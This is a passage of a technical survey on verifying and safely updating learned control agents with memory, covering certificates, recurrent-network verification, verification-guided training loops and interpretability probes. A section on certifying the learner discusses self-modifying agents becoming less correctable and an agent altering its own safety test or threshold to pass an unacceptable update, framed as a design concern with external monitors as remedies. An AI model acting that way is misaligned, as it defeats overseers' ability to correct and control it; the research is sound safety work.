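The same method applies to memory. In a run with a hazard, let t be the number of blank steps left after the alarm and define B = 0.3 − 0.95^t · h. Each blank step reduces t by 1 and multiplies h by 0.95, so B stays constant. At the junction t is 0, and the agent goes only if h is below 0.3, which means B is positive. Just after the alarm h is 1, so in every corridor of up to 23 blank steps B starts at or below 0 and stays there, and the agent never enters a hazard. At 24 steps, B starts at about +0.008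 and the agent enters hazards.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. It is continuous, equals 0 at the target and is positive everywhere else, and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every state x other than the target. In the steering example, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. A Lyapunov function can also help to prove safety. If all states with V below some number c are safe, and V falls throughout that region, a run that starts there never leaves and so stays safe.

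Engineers can rarely write down such functions for a complex system, so they often train a neural network to represent one. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and a violation at any other state can invalidate the proof. Suppose the steering policy sends the vehicle into a wall when its offset is between 0.900 and 0.901 metres. A check at 1,000 random offsets within a metre of the centre has about a 61% chance of missing this fault. Marzari and colleagues therefore conclude that systems with learned certificates still need verification, because the certificate itself must be checked.

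To validate a learned certificate, the designer combines the policy, the certificate and a model of the world into one network, then uses a verifier to check whether the conditions hold in every state. One competition benchmark applies this method to control tasks with two to six state variables. It includes certificates from initial training and certificates that their designers had fine-tuned. Three tools solved all twelve cases, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six.

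A second benchmark concerns Lyapunov functions for a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. The two leading tools solved all 80 problems, and the next best solved nine. A small neural network stands in for the drone's physics, so a proof covers the network's version of the drone, and applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### Which memories can real histories produce?

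Verifying a recurrent agent requires knowing which values its memory can have when it makes a decision. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call these the feasible hidden states. They define a violation as a feasible hidden state that, together with the current observation, makes the policy choose an unsafe action. The feasible states are hard to determine because they depend on the policy, the world and the whole history and usually fill only a small, irregular part of the hidden-state space.

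A memory with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, shows what goes wrong. h₁ becomes 1 if the alarm sounds and stays at 0 otherwise, while h₂ is always 1 at the entrance. Each blank step multiplies both by 0.9, and at the junction the agent stops if h₁ is at least half of h₂. After an alarm the two numbers are always equal, so the agent stops however long the corridor is.

Suppose the junction may come after anything from 0 to 10 blank steps. A verifier that uses separate intervals computes that each number lies between 0.35 and 1 after an alarm. This box includes the point h₁ = 0.35, h₂ = 1, where the agent goes. The verifier therefore can't prove the agent safe and may return that point as a counterexample. No history leads to it, because the alarm value would have to decay for 10 steps and the clock value for none. About 5% of the box consists of such false violations, and there are no real ones.

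Unrolling is one way to avoid this. It copies the recurrent network once for each time step and connects the copies into one long network without loops, which an ordinary verifier can check. Marzari and Marchesini note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* adds that checking every possible sequence of observations in a POMDP is intractable. With only two possible observations per step, a run of 50 steps has about 10^15 sequences.

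Another approach is to find an invariant, a relation that holds at the start and that every update preserves. In the example, h₁ = h₂ holds when the alarm sounds and after each blank step, and it guarantees that the agent stops, which proves safety in corridors of any length. But this relation was easy to see only because the network was designed by hand. For trained nonlinear networks, Marzari and Marchesini report that precise invariants are hard to compute and that the results are often conservative.

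*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that computes the exact set of states a recurrent ReLU network can reach, without unrolling the network. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which describe sets through linear equations with both continuous and two-valued variables, so they can express the on and off cases of a ReLU as well as relations such as h₁ = h₂. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe state to find the input sequences that lead there. Exact sets come to require a lot of computation, so the user can choose a coarser approximation. Passing the resulting safety test proves that the agent is safe, but a safe agent may fail it.

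A designer can also avoid the continuous memory by extracting a finite-state controller from the network and verifying that instead, as *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) proposes. The competition offers little evidence on how well any of these approaches scales, because its overview of the benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, although several of its tools support them.

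### Estimating violations over feasible memories

Marzari and Marchesini prove that measuring the unsafe part of the feasible set exactly is #P-hard, and propose a statistical method, RNN-ProVe. During training, it records which hidden states occur in which world states, and uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a given world state. To evaluate a world state, the method samples hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and runs the policy on the rest. The estimated violation rate is the share of the remaining hidden states that lead to an unsafe action.

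They tested it on agents that use gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network, to navigate grids with obstacles. The baseline calculates the rate from linear bounds and uses the same classifier.

| Grid | Hidden units | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Random sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
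| 16×16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

On the smallest grid they could also list the feasible states exactly, which gave a rate of 1.44%. Without the classifier, the estimate was about 17 times too high, because no history produces most of the sampled memories. The 13% rate on the middle grid came from policies that had performed well in training, so their average reward had hidden the problem. The largest network they checked had 32 hidden units per agent, in a task where two agents push a box together.

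These percentages don't give the chance of a collision in an actual run, because the method gives every accepted hidden state the same weight, whether it occurs in one run in a million or in every run. With finitely many observations and a limit on the length of a run, only finitely many hidden states are also feasible, and they have no volume. In the two-number example, they are eleven points on a diagonal. The classifier replaces such points with a region around them, and the estimate describes that region.

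The stated error margins also seem too narrow. For the 16×16 grid, Marzari and Marchesini give a margin of 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence. Their theorem adds the classifier's error rate, 1.64%, to the sampling error. But the violation rate is a share of the accepted states only, and the classifier accepted 12.7% of the samples. If it misclassified 1.64% of all samples, and every mistake was a wrongly accepted state, about an eighth of the accepted states would be mistakes. The true rate could then differ from the estimate by much more than the margin.

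Even with the stated margin, the result for the 16×16 grid is compatible with any violation rate from 0 to 3.4%, so it can't prove that the agent meets a strict requirement such as the corridor's limit of 0.001. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations need very large samples. Extra sampling takes little time at these speeds, but a margin of 0.001 would also require a classifier that is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

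### Transformers

A transformer stores a sequence of inputs instead of keeping a recurrent memory vector, and uses a mechanism called attention to compute how much weight to give each input. Marzari and colleagues identify two obstacles to verification. The attention weights come from multiplications and the softmax function, so the network isn't piecewise linear like a ReLU network. The stored history can also vary in length, which existing methods don't represent well.

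The vision transformers in the competition show how large a network verifiers can handle. These networks classify small images and have two or three layers and three attention heads, the units that compute attention weights. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, to make verification easier. Their accuracy on unaltered images is about 60%. The verifiers tried to prove that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. With 100 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases and Vibecheck proved 111.

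A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier. Its designers had removed the images that were easy to prove and those for which a standard attack could find a counterexample. With few or no known counterexamples left, a tool that always answered "safe" could also get a perfect score. ACT gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample ten times on other benchmarks.

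The competition also includes larger networks with transformer parts. One benchmark checks image generators, some of them vision transformers, joined to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the image. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range. The two leading tools solved 20 of the 21 problems.

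In one text benchmark, tools try to verify a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate transformer, which the proof does not cover, first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their numerical versions. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box. The leading tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. As with the recurrent memory, a box can include points that no real input produces, so some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

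## Can verification and gradient steps be combined in one design loop?

A design loop can combine verification with gradient steps by training an agent, checking it with a verifier, adding any counterexamples to the training data, and training again. Exact checks on a recurrent network are slow or impossible, so most of these loops check a small finite-state controller extracted from the network.

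### Learning from a teacher that sees everything

In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) start with a teacher that sees the full state of the world, which makes a good policy easy to compute. They record the teacher's runs, keep only what the real agent could observe, and train a recurrent network to predict the teacher's actions. They then make a table of the network's action probabilities for each observation and memory state, and check it with PRISM or Storm.

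The first agent usually needs correction. In the corridor, 36% of runs with an alarm contain a hazard. A teacher that sees the hazard stops in those runs and continues in the others. A network that imitates the teacher learns to stop after only 36% of alarms, so even with perfect memory it enters a hazard in 6.4% of all runs.

If the check fails, the procedure marks a world state as critical when the chance of a violation from there exceeds a threshold, and marks an action as critical when it may lead to such a state. A linear program then moves probability away from the critical actions, one observation at a time. The improved table generates new runs from the critical states, and the network trains on those runs. In the corridor, this teaches the agent to stop after more alarms.

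The correction doesn't change the memory, because the designer writes its transition rule by hand. One such rule moves to a new memory state whenever an observation repeats. If the rule sometimes fails to keep the alarm in memory, going when the agent is calm is also a critical action. The linear program then makes the agent stop more often when it is calm, although the fault is in the memory.

In one benchmark, a robot must cross a grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. The baseline, PRISM-POMDP, works with the probabilities of the hidden states and finds nearly optimal policies on small problems.

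| Grid | Memory states | States in the checked model | Chance of success | Time | PRISM-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1 | 1,088 | 0.82 | 23 s | 0.93 in 1,035 s |
| 4×4 | 8 | 53,477 | 0.92 | 85 s | – |
| 10×10 | 1 | 49,060 | 0.79 | 823 s | out of memory |
| 10×10 | 4 | 950,101 | 0.85 | 1,489 s | – |
| 10×10 | 8 | 1,900,197 | 0.81 | 1,805 s | – |
| 30×30 | 1 | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 25,191 s | out of memory |

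On the 10×10 grid, a controller with eight memory states did worse than one with four, possibly because a larger controller needs more training data. For the 30×30 grid, the network learned from runs on a 10×10 grid, but the check covered the full 30×30 model. The run on the 40×40 grid exceeded the 100,000-second time limit.

The method scored 2% to 6% below a standard solver on RockSample, a task in which the agent can check a rock before deciding what to do with it. The training runs never contained the checking action, presumably because a teacher that sees everything has no reason to check. An agent trained only on such runs doesn't learn to look for information.

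### Extracting the memory from the network

Carr and colleagues (2020) derive the controller's memory from the network instead of writing it by hand. They insert a small component that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1, so the compressed memory can take at most 3^B values. Each value that occurs in simulation becomes one agent state of the controller, and they fill in its transition table from the recorded steps between values.

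When a check fails, the controller may have too few agent states to copy the network, which can be fixed by raising B, or the network may need more training. To choose between these remedies, the procedure measures the entropy of the action probabilities in the critical states. This entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and 1 when it chooses all actions equally often. High entropy suggests that the network is choosing actions nearly at random, so the procedure retrains it. If the entropy is low, the procedure raises B to give the controller more memory.

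The paper's worked example uses a threshold of 0.5, which also gives sensible results in the corridor. When a controller with one agent state imitates the all-seeing teacher, it stops at 10% of junctions. Its entropy is 0.47, so the procedure adds memory. A controller that remembers the alarm but stops after only 36% of alarms has an entropy of 0.94, so the procedure retrains the network. But the test is only a heuristic. If hazards occurred in 12% of runs instead of 10%, the entropy of the one-state controller would be 0.53, and the procedure would retrain the network first, even though training cannot give a one-state controller memory.

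Extracted memory helped most on the larger problems. It reduced the expected cost from 100.2 with the handwritten memory to 23.0 in a maze of the largest size tested, and from 531 to 35.3 on a 25×25 grid. On the smallest mazes, the handwritten memory was slightly better. Carr and colleagues say their results are within 2% of the optimum, but their table includes larger gaps. On a medium-sized maze, the cost was 13.29, about 10% above a standard solver's 12.04.

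In one navigation task, the whole procedure took 312 seconds, of which training and retraining took 206 and checking the controller took 2.2. A designer who uses finite controllers can therefore check every version without adding much time.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu extended this work in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). They report controllers that satisfy temporal-logic requirements in POMDPs with up to millions of states, about a thousand times as many as comparable methods could handle.

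### Gradient steps on the worst case

A user who doesn't know which world the agent will face can describe a family of possible worlds. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) studies finite families of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations but differ in transition probabilities and rewards. One member is the real world, and it stays the same throughout the run. This assumption is less pessimistic than an interval model, which may let the environment change its probabilities at every step.

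If J_i(θ) is the controller's expected reward in member i, its robust score is

J(θ) = min over i of J_i(θ).

The RFPG algorithm alternates between a verified search and gradient ascent. The tool PAYNT finds the member of the family in which the current controller scores worst. RFPG then computes the exact gradient for that member, takes ten gradient steps on the controller's action and memory tables, and searches again. Checking every member separately would take too long for large families, so RFPG merges transitions that are identical in many members, which lets PAYNT analyse them together.

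The robust score J has no ordinary gradient where two members tie for worst, and a step that raises the agent's score in one member may lower it in another. Suppose the corridor family has two members. Member A is the usual corridor with c = 20, where the agent scores −1.1 + 1.82k. Member B has no hazards, but its alarm sounds in 60% of runs, so the agent scores 1 − 0.6k. At k = 0.85, A is the worse member and J is 0.447. A gradient step of size 0.1 on A raises k to its maximum of 1, which makes B the worse member and lowers J to 0.4.

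Galesloot and colleagues handle this by making the steps smaller over time and returning the best controller found in any round. They don't guarantee that the score improves steadily or reaches the global maximum. In the two-member family, the maximum is about 0.479, at k = 0.868. The agent with this k enters a hazard in 1.3% of runs in A, while an agent with perfect memory enters none. A loop that improves the worst-case reward can therefore increase violations, so the safety requirement needs to be checked separately.

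The next table compares RFPG with the best of four baselines. RFPG trained on the whole family scores 1, and higher is better. The baselines trained on ten randomly chosen members because running them on the full families was infeasible. The last column shows RFPG trained on only the same ten members.

| Family | Members | Best baseline | RFPG on ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
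| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The full search clearly helped on the three largest families. But on Avoid, RFPG did better when given only ten of the 1,600 members. This may be because every method had one hour, and searching a larger family leaves less time for gradient steps. On DPM, Galesloot and colleagues also tried training on a randomly chosen member in each round, and the robust score was much lower and fluctuated widely.

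### Lexpop

RFPG computes an exact gradient over the whole state space, which is slow when each POMDP in the family is large. Lexpop, built by Hudák and colleagues, instead trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator. It uses the model itself only to check the extracted controller, with Storm for a single POMDP and PAYNT for a family. For a family, each round adds the worst member to the training set, so the network keeps training on earlier failures as well as the latest one.

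Lexpop can extract the controller in two ways. The first uses an algorithm called Alergia, which arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges those after which the network behaves in statistically similar ways. If the network is equivalent to some finite-state controller, Alergia recovers that controller given unlimited data. The second method trains another network whose memory has a fixed number of discrete states. Choosing a discrete state isn't differentiable, so training uses a smooth approximation and gradually sharpens it. The designer then queries this network for every combination of agent state and observation to get the controller's tables. This method has no convergence guarantee, but it lets the designer set the controller's size, and it usually did at least as well as Alergia.

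The baseline for single POMDPs is SAYNT, a model-based solver, and the baseline for families of POMDPs is RFPG. The controllers in this table come from the second extraction method.

| Problem | States | Members | Baseline | Network, simulated | Controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 1 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 1 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
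| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | – | 294.7 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | – | −218 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228 | – | −171 |
| moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | – | −87 |

Lexpop outperformed the baselines on the large problems but did worse on several small ones, where the baselines could make full use of the model. The gap on moving obstacles arose partly because Hudák and colleagues limited RFPG, which couldn't finish its first round with a larger controller, to one agent state.

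The values in the last column are exact within the model, but not necessarily good. For example, the drone controller has a verified 58% chance of reaching its target, which would prove the agent unacceptable under most safety requirements.

Extraction also loses some performance. In the maze, the network beat SAYNT but the extracted controller didn't. On avoid-large, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues traced this to the controller's limited memory. When they removed the discrete states from the second network, it performed as well as the original.

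The reward used to train the network differs from the objective the verifier checks. When the agent must reach a target, Hudák and colleagues give 40 points for arrival and no penalty for failure, because penalties tended to make the agents too cautious. A badly chosen reward can still produce a poor agent, but the final check measures the agent's performance on the original objective.

### Refining the abstraction

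A verifier that describes the agent too coarsely may report a failure that can't occur. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement deals with this by refining the description only where a counterexample shows that it's too coarse. Trainify, a framework that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to reinforcement learning. It divides a continuous state space into boxes, trains an agent that takes the same action throughout each box, and checks the agent on the boxes. If the check fails, it splits the relevant boxes and trains again.

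The one-number network with its original threshold of 0.5 illustrates refinement. Suppose the verifier records only whether h is below 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. One blank step multiplies h by 0.95, so the upper interval becomes 0.475 to 0.95. Part of that interval is below 0.5, so the verifier reports that the agent may forget an alarm after a single step. This counterexample is false because forgetting takes 14 steps.

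Splitting the upper box at 0.526 delays the false report by one step. With 14 boxes above 0.5, the verifier can prove that the agent remembers the alarm in every corridor of up to 13 blank steps. The counterexample in a corridor of 14 steps is real, and removing it requires changing the agent.

An agent whose action is constant within each box of inputs is easier to verify than an ordinary network because the verifier doesn't have to bound the output over a continuous range of inputs. The verifier still has to track how the continuous environment changes between decisions.

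### Repairing a controller without retraining it

Retraining changes the whole policy and may introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that instead changes the controller's action only in selected boxes of the state space. ReachECO first computes which states the controller can reach. When the computed set touches an unsafe state, changing the last action may not help. For example, a car already going too fast will crash even if it brakes.

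ReachECO looks for another action that has a safe continuation. If it finds none, it moves back one step and looks for a continuation that is one step longer. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same box, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment that satisfies them all. ReachECO then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

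Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as safe is safe for the stated horizon, provided the computed sets contain every state the real system can reach. They also prove that the procedure always ends, because the numbers of boxes, actions and steps are finite, but it may return "unknown". If ReachECO tries every action and the solver never times out, it finds a repair whenever one exists in its approximation of the system.

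ReachECO was tested on three simulated control tasks, including one in which a car follows another at a safe distance. In that task, it repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for runs of any length. Given only the definition of a crash, it took about 19 seconds per controller and changed 12.6% of the boxes. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures changed 97%, even though that method was also given the states from which a crash was unavoidable. Fine-tuning with only the definition of a crash produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

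In another task, a controller drove 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 boxes was enough for the verifier to certify the controller. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verifier's approximation was too coarse.

These controllers see the full state and have no memory. In the corridor, however, a calm agent can't tell whether the junction is clear or has a hazard whose alarm it has forgotten. A repair that changes only actions would have to make the calm agent stop every time. To keep the vehicle moving, the repair must change the transition rule so that the agent doesn't forget the alarm.

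### What a successful loop guarantees

The proof covers only the controller that the verifier checked, not the network it came from. Suppose a designer extracts a controller from the one-number network using only runs with up to 13 blank steps. The network remembers every alarm in those runs, so a controller with two agent states that never forgets imitates it perfectly. The verifier then proves that this controller enters no hazards in a corridor of 50 steps, but the network forgets every alarm in that corridor and enters a hazard in 10% of runs.

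The designer should therefore deploy the controller and accept any loss of performance. Carr and colleagues warned of this problem in 2019, and added that their network did not always give the same output for the same input. If the designer must deploy the network, successfully verifying the controller is at most a reason to test the network further.

The loops may also never find an agent that passes. Whether a suitable controller exists is undecidable in general, so designers limit the search. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds, while RFPG and the family version of Lexpop stopped after an hour. The requirement may still be possible to meet even if a loop stops without success.

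A change that helps an agent meet one requirement may make it fail another. Lowering the forgetting rate from 1% to 0.4% brought the 50-step corridor within the 2% limit on hazards. Suppose that a stopped vehicle waits until its memory returns to calm before it drives on, and that any hazard clears soon after it stops. The user also requires the vehicle to leave within 300 steps in 95% of cases. It leaves in time in 95.1% of cases at a forgetting rate of 1%, but in only 70% at 0.4%. The designer therefore has to check every requirement after each change, including those the previous agent met.

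### Updating an agent that is already in use

An agent may continue to learn after the designer verifies it. Each gradient step produces a new θ, and the old proof still applies only if it covered a range of parameters that includes the new value. If a good model of the world exists, the designer can verify the new agent before using it. Without such a model, the designer needs evidence from real runs, and collecting it may be dangerous.

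The algorithm of Velicheti and colleagues runs each candidate design in the real environment to estimate its score. If the optimiser tries a transition rule that discards every alarm, 100 runs of the usual policy will send the vehicle into about ten hazards before the optimiser rejects that design for its low score.

High-confidence policy improvement avoids this by evaluating a candidate on data from the old agent, which is already in use. It weights each recorded run by the run's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old agent. For example, if the old agent forgets the alarm with probability 1% at each of ten blank steps, and the candidate with probability 0.4%, a run in which the old agent forgot gets a weight of about 0.4, and one in which it remembered gets about 1.06. The weighted average estimates the candidate's hazard rate before the candidate has driven.

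The designer must record the agent states as well as the actions, and the old agent must have some chance of doing anything the candidate might do. The weights also become extreme in long runs. If a run contains 100 random choices, each 10% more likely under the candidate than under the old agent, its weight is about 13,800, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The method therefore works best for small changes to the agent.

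Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, put the user's safety requirement into the definition of the learning algorithm. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Let D be the data, a(D) the agent that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of harm that should not exceed zero, such as the hazard rate minus 2%. The algorithm must satisfy

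Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses δ, for example 5%. A common design divides the data in two. The algorithm uses one part to find a promising candidate, and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, which counts as meeting the requirement because the old agent stays in use. The separation matters because a candidate chosen for its good results on some data will tend to look better on that data than it is.

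In the corridor, 600 independent test runs with at most six hazard entries would show with 95% confidence that the hazard-entry rate is below 2%. An agent with a true rate of 1.05% passes this test only about 56% of the time, so the algorithm will often reject an acceptable agent. As with ranges learned from data, the 95% confidence holds only while the agent operates in the conditions the test data came from.

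### An error budget for many updates

If each of 100 updates has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its test, the designer should expect some unsafe agents to get through. An error budget limits the total chance of this. The designer can allow update number i an error probability of

δ_i = 0.05 / (i(i + 1)).

These allowances add up to at most 5%, however many updates there are. If every test uses new runs and permits no violations, the number of runs needed to establish the 2% limit grows slowly:

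| Update | Allowed error | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 183 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 381 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 605 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 833 |

Testing all of the first 1,000 updates still takes about 734,000 runs, and the candidates must be much safer than the limit to pass. An agent with a true rate of 1.05% has about a one-in-seven chance of passing the first test. The budget is more practical if the designer makes many gradient steps in simulation and tests only the versions that are ready for use. The old version stays in control until a new one passes.

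### Certifying the learner

Checking every update shows that each new agent is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the learning process can still correct future mistakes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that certifying the current policy does not certify the learner that will produce its successors. They are concerned with agents that can modify themselves, including what they can represent, how they learn from new data, and which changes they accept. Such an agent might pass every behavioural test while becoming less "teachable", the authors' term for being able to respond to correction.

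A similar problem can arise without self-modification. An agent that stops at every junction passes any test for hazards, but it may be on the plateau where further training can't improve its memory. In this design loop, the designer controls the optimiser and can restart from an earlier θ, but an agent that rewrites its own learning procedure might remove that option.

The experimental evidence for the argument is weak. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it, then gave both versions the same corrective training. Accuracy before the correction was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction improved accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second, but the reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points, so the difference could easily be noise. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a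 toy illustration.

One objection is that fixed limits on behaviour are safer than relying on an agent to remain correctable. Wang and colleagues accept that such limits are necessary in deployment, but point out that limiting an agent's current actions doesn't ensure that later corrections will work. Another objection is that preserving the ability to learn may reduce performance. They accept this loss too, and compare it to a car keeping its braking distance.

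Their proposal requires each update to leave the agent sufficiently responsive to correction, in addition to maintaining or improving performance. To test this, the designer applies a fixed set of corrective examples to a copy of the agent and measures how much its behaviour changes, including on new cases. In the corridor, the designer could give each new version the same number of gradient steps on a revised reward and measure the change in k. The designer could combine this with the error budget, so that a version enters use only if it passes the safety test and still learns from correction.

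The mechanism that applies these conditions must be outside the agent's control. If the agent can change the test or the threshold, it can make an unacceptable update pass. Wang and colleagues suggest external approval, monitors that the agent can't alter, and hardware restrictions, and acknowledge that each has limits.

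## What does inspecting the agent's internal states add?

An inspector who says that an agent's state means "a warning was seen" is claiming both that the agent enters this state when there has been a warning and that its behaviour depends on the state. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain networks through their internal activations, test these claims separately. To test the first, they usually fit a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity such as "alarm" from the activations. To test the second, they change the activations and check whether the agent then acts as the inspector's interpretation predicts.

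An inspector can answer both questions from a finite-state controller's tables. In a network, a probe can succeed by using information that the policy does not use. Suppose the alarm network's memory has two numbers. The policy uses h₁, which is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, plus some noise. It does not use h₂, which is exactly 0.001 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. A probe that multiplies h₂ by 1,000 detects every alarm. But if the inspector adds 0.001 to h₂ in a run without an alarm, the probe reports an alarm and the vehicle still goes.

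### Reducing a policy to a readable machine

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced the rounding method that Carr and colleagues later adapted to obtain controllers for verification. Koul and colleagues rounded both the network's observations and its memory, then put the rounded versions back into the running network, so that every action had to depend on them. If the score stays the same, the rounding has kept what the policy needs. When the rounded network performed worse than the original, they trained it further to imitate the original.

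They first tried this on small tasks where they knew the correct machine, and recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 cases. They then applied the method to networks that play six Atari games. The ranges in this table cover four sizes of the rounded code.

| Game | Original score | Score after rounding | Score after further training | Memory states in the final machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
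| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

The scores before further training are the cleaner test, because the extra training teaches the rounded network to imitate the original. By those scores, the method worked on four games and failed on two. In Breakout, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The rounded network never pressed it and ran out of time, because the rounding reproduced such rare situations poorly. Rounding could also lose a warning signal that is rarely active.

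The machines also showed how the networks used memory. In Pong, the next state depended only on the current observation, so the network didn't need memory. In Bowling, the machine treated every screen image as the same observation. The network was playing a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen, which wasn't obvious from watching it play. The network scored 60 because these versions of the games were deterministic. If the game varied from run to run, the sequence could fail.

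*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such machines. The proposed states must predict transitions in held-out data, and editing a state must have the effect that the state implies. The paper also compares the results with those from an untrained network to rule out structure that would appear without learning.

### Decoding beliefs about the world

A network may track probabilities instead of a few discrete facts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict symbols from a source with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a belief state, which here is the probability that the source is in each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. Shai and colleagues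 used linear regression to find a plane within the space of the network's 64 activations where the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found such geometry in recurrent networks too.

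In another experiment, the source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on both. The final layer didn't contain the beliefs, but all the layers together did. Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so the final layer can drop the distinction between them. Similarly, until the vehicle in the corridor reaches the junction, it drives on whether or not it detected an alarm, so an inspector who looks only near the network's output may wrongly conclude that the network no longer stores that information.

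These experiments decoded beliefs without testing whether the network used them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the original network for the three-state source, by moving the activations towards a chosen belief and comparing the network's next prediction with the prediction that follows from that belief. The decoding and steering errors below are mean squared errors.

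| How they found the directions to edit | Decoding error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for the edits with the best effect | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The plain probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering with it had virtually no effect. The reason is the same as for the faint copy in h₂. If a direction in the activations has variance σ² and covariance q with the target, regression on n examples gives it the weight

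q / (σ² + λ/n),

where λ sets the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. In this network, one direction with a variance of about 10^(−18) held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A penalty prevents this, but too large a penalty makes steering worse again. Emneby and colleagues therefore chose λ by how well the steering worked. Choosing it by accuracy on new data wouldn't have helped, because the plain probe still decoded better than the penalised one on sequences it hadn't seen.

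The same problem appeared in the language model Llama-2-7B when researchers tried to change the birth year it predicts for a named person. Plain regression did no better than leaving the model alone. The penalised probe roughly halved the error, so even the best edits gave only partial control.

Steering can also work when a network tracks several things at once. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) trained transformers to predict two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks kept their beliefs about each agent in separate parts of the activations. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history closed about 98% of the gap between the old prediction and the one the new belief implies. This method was not effective for some other processes.

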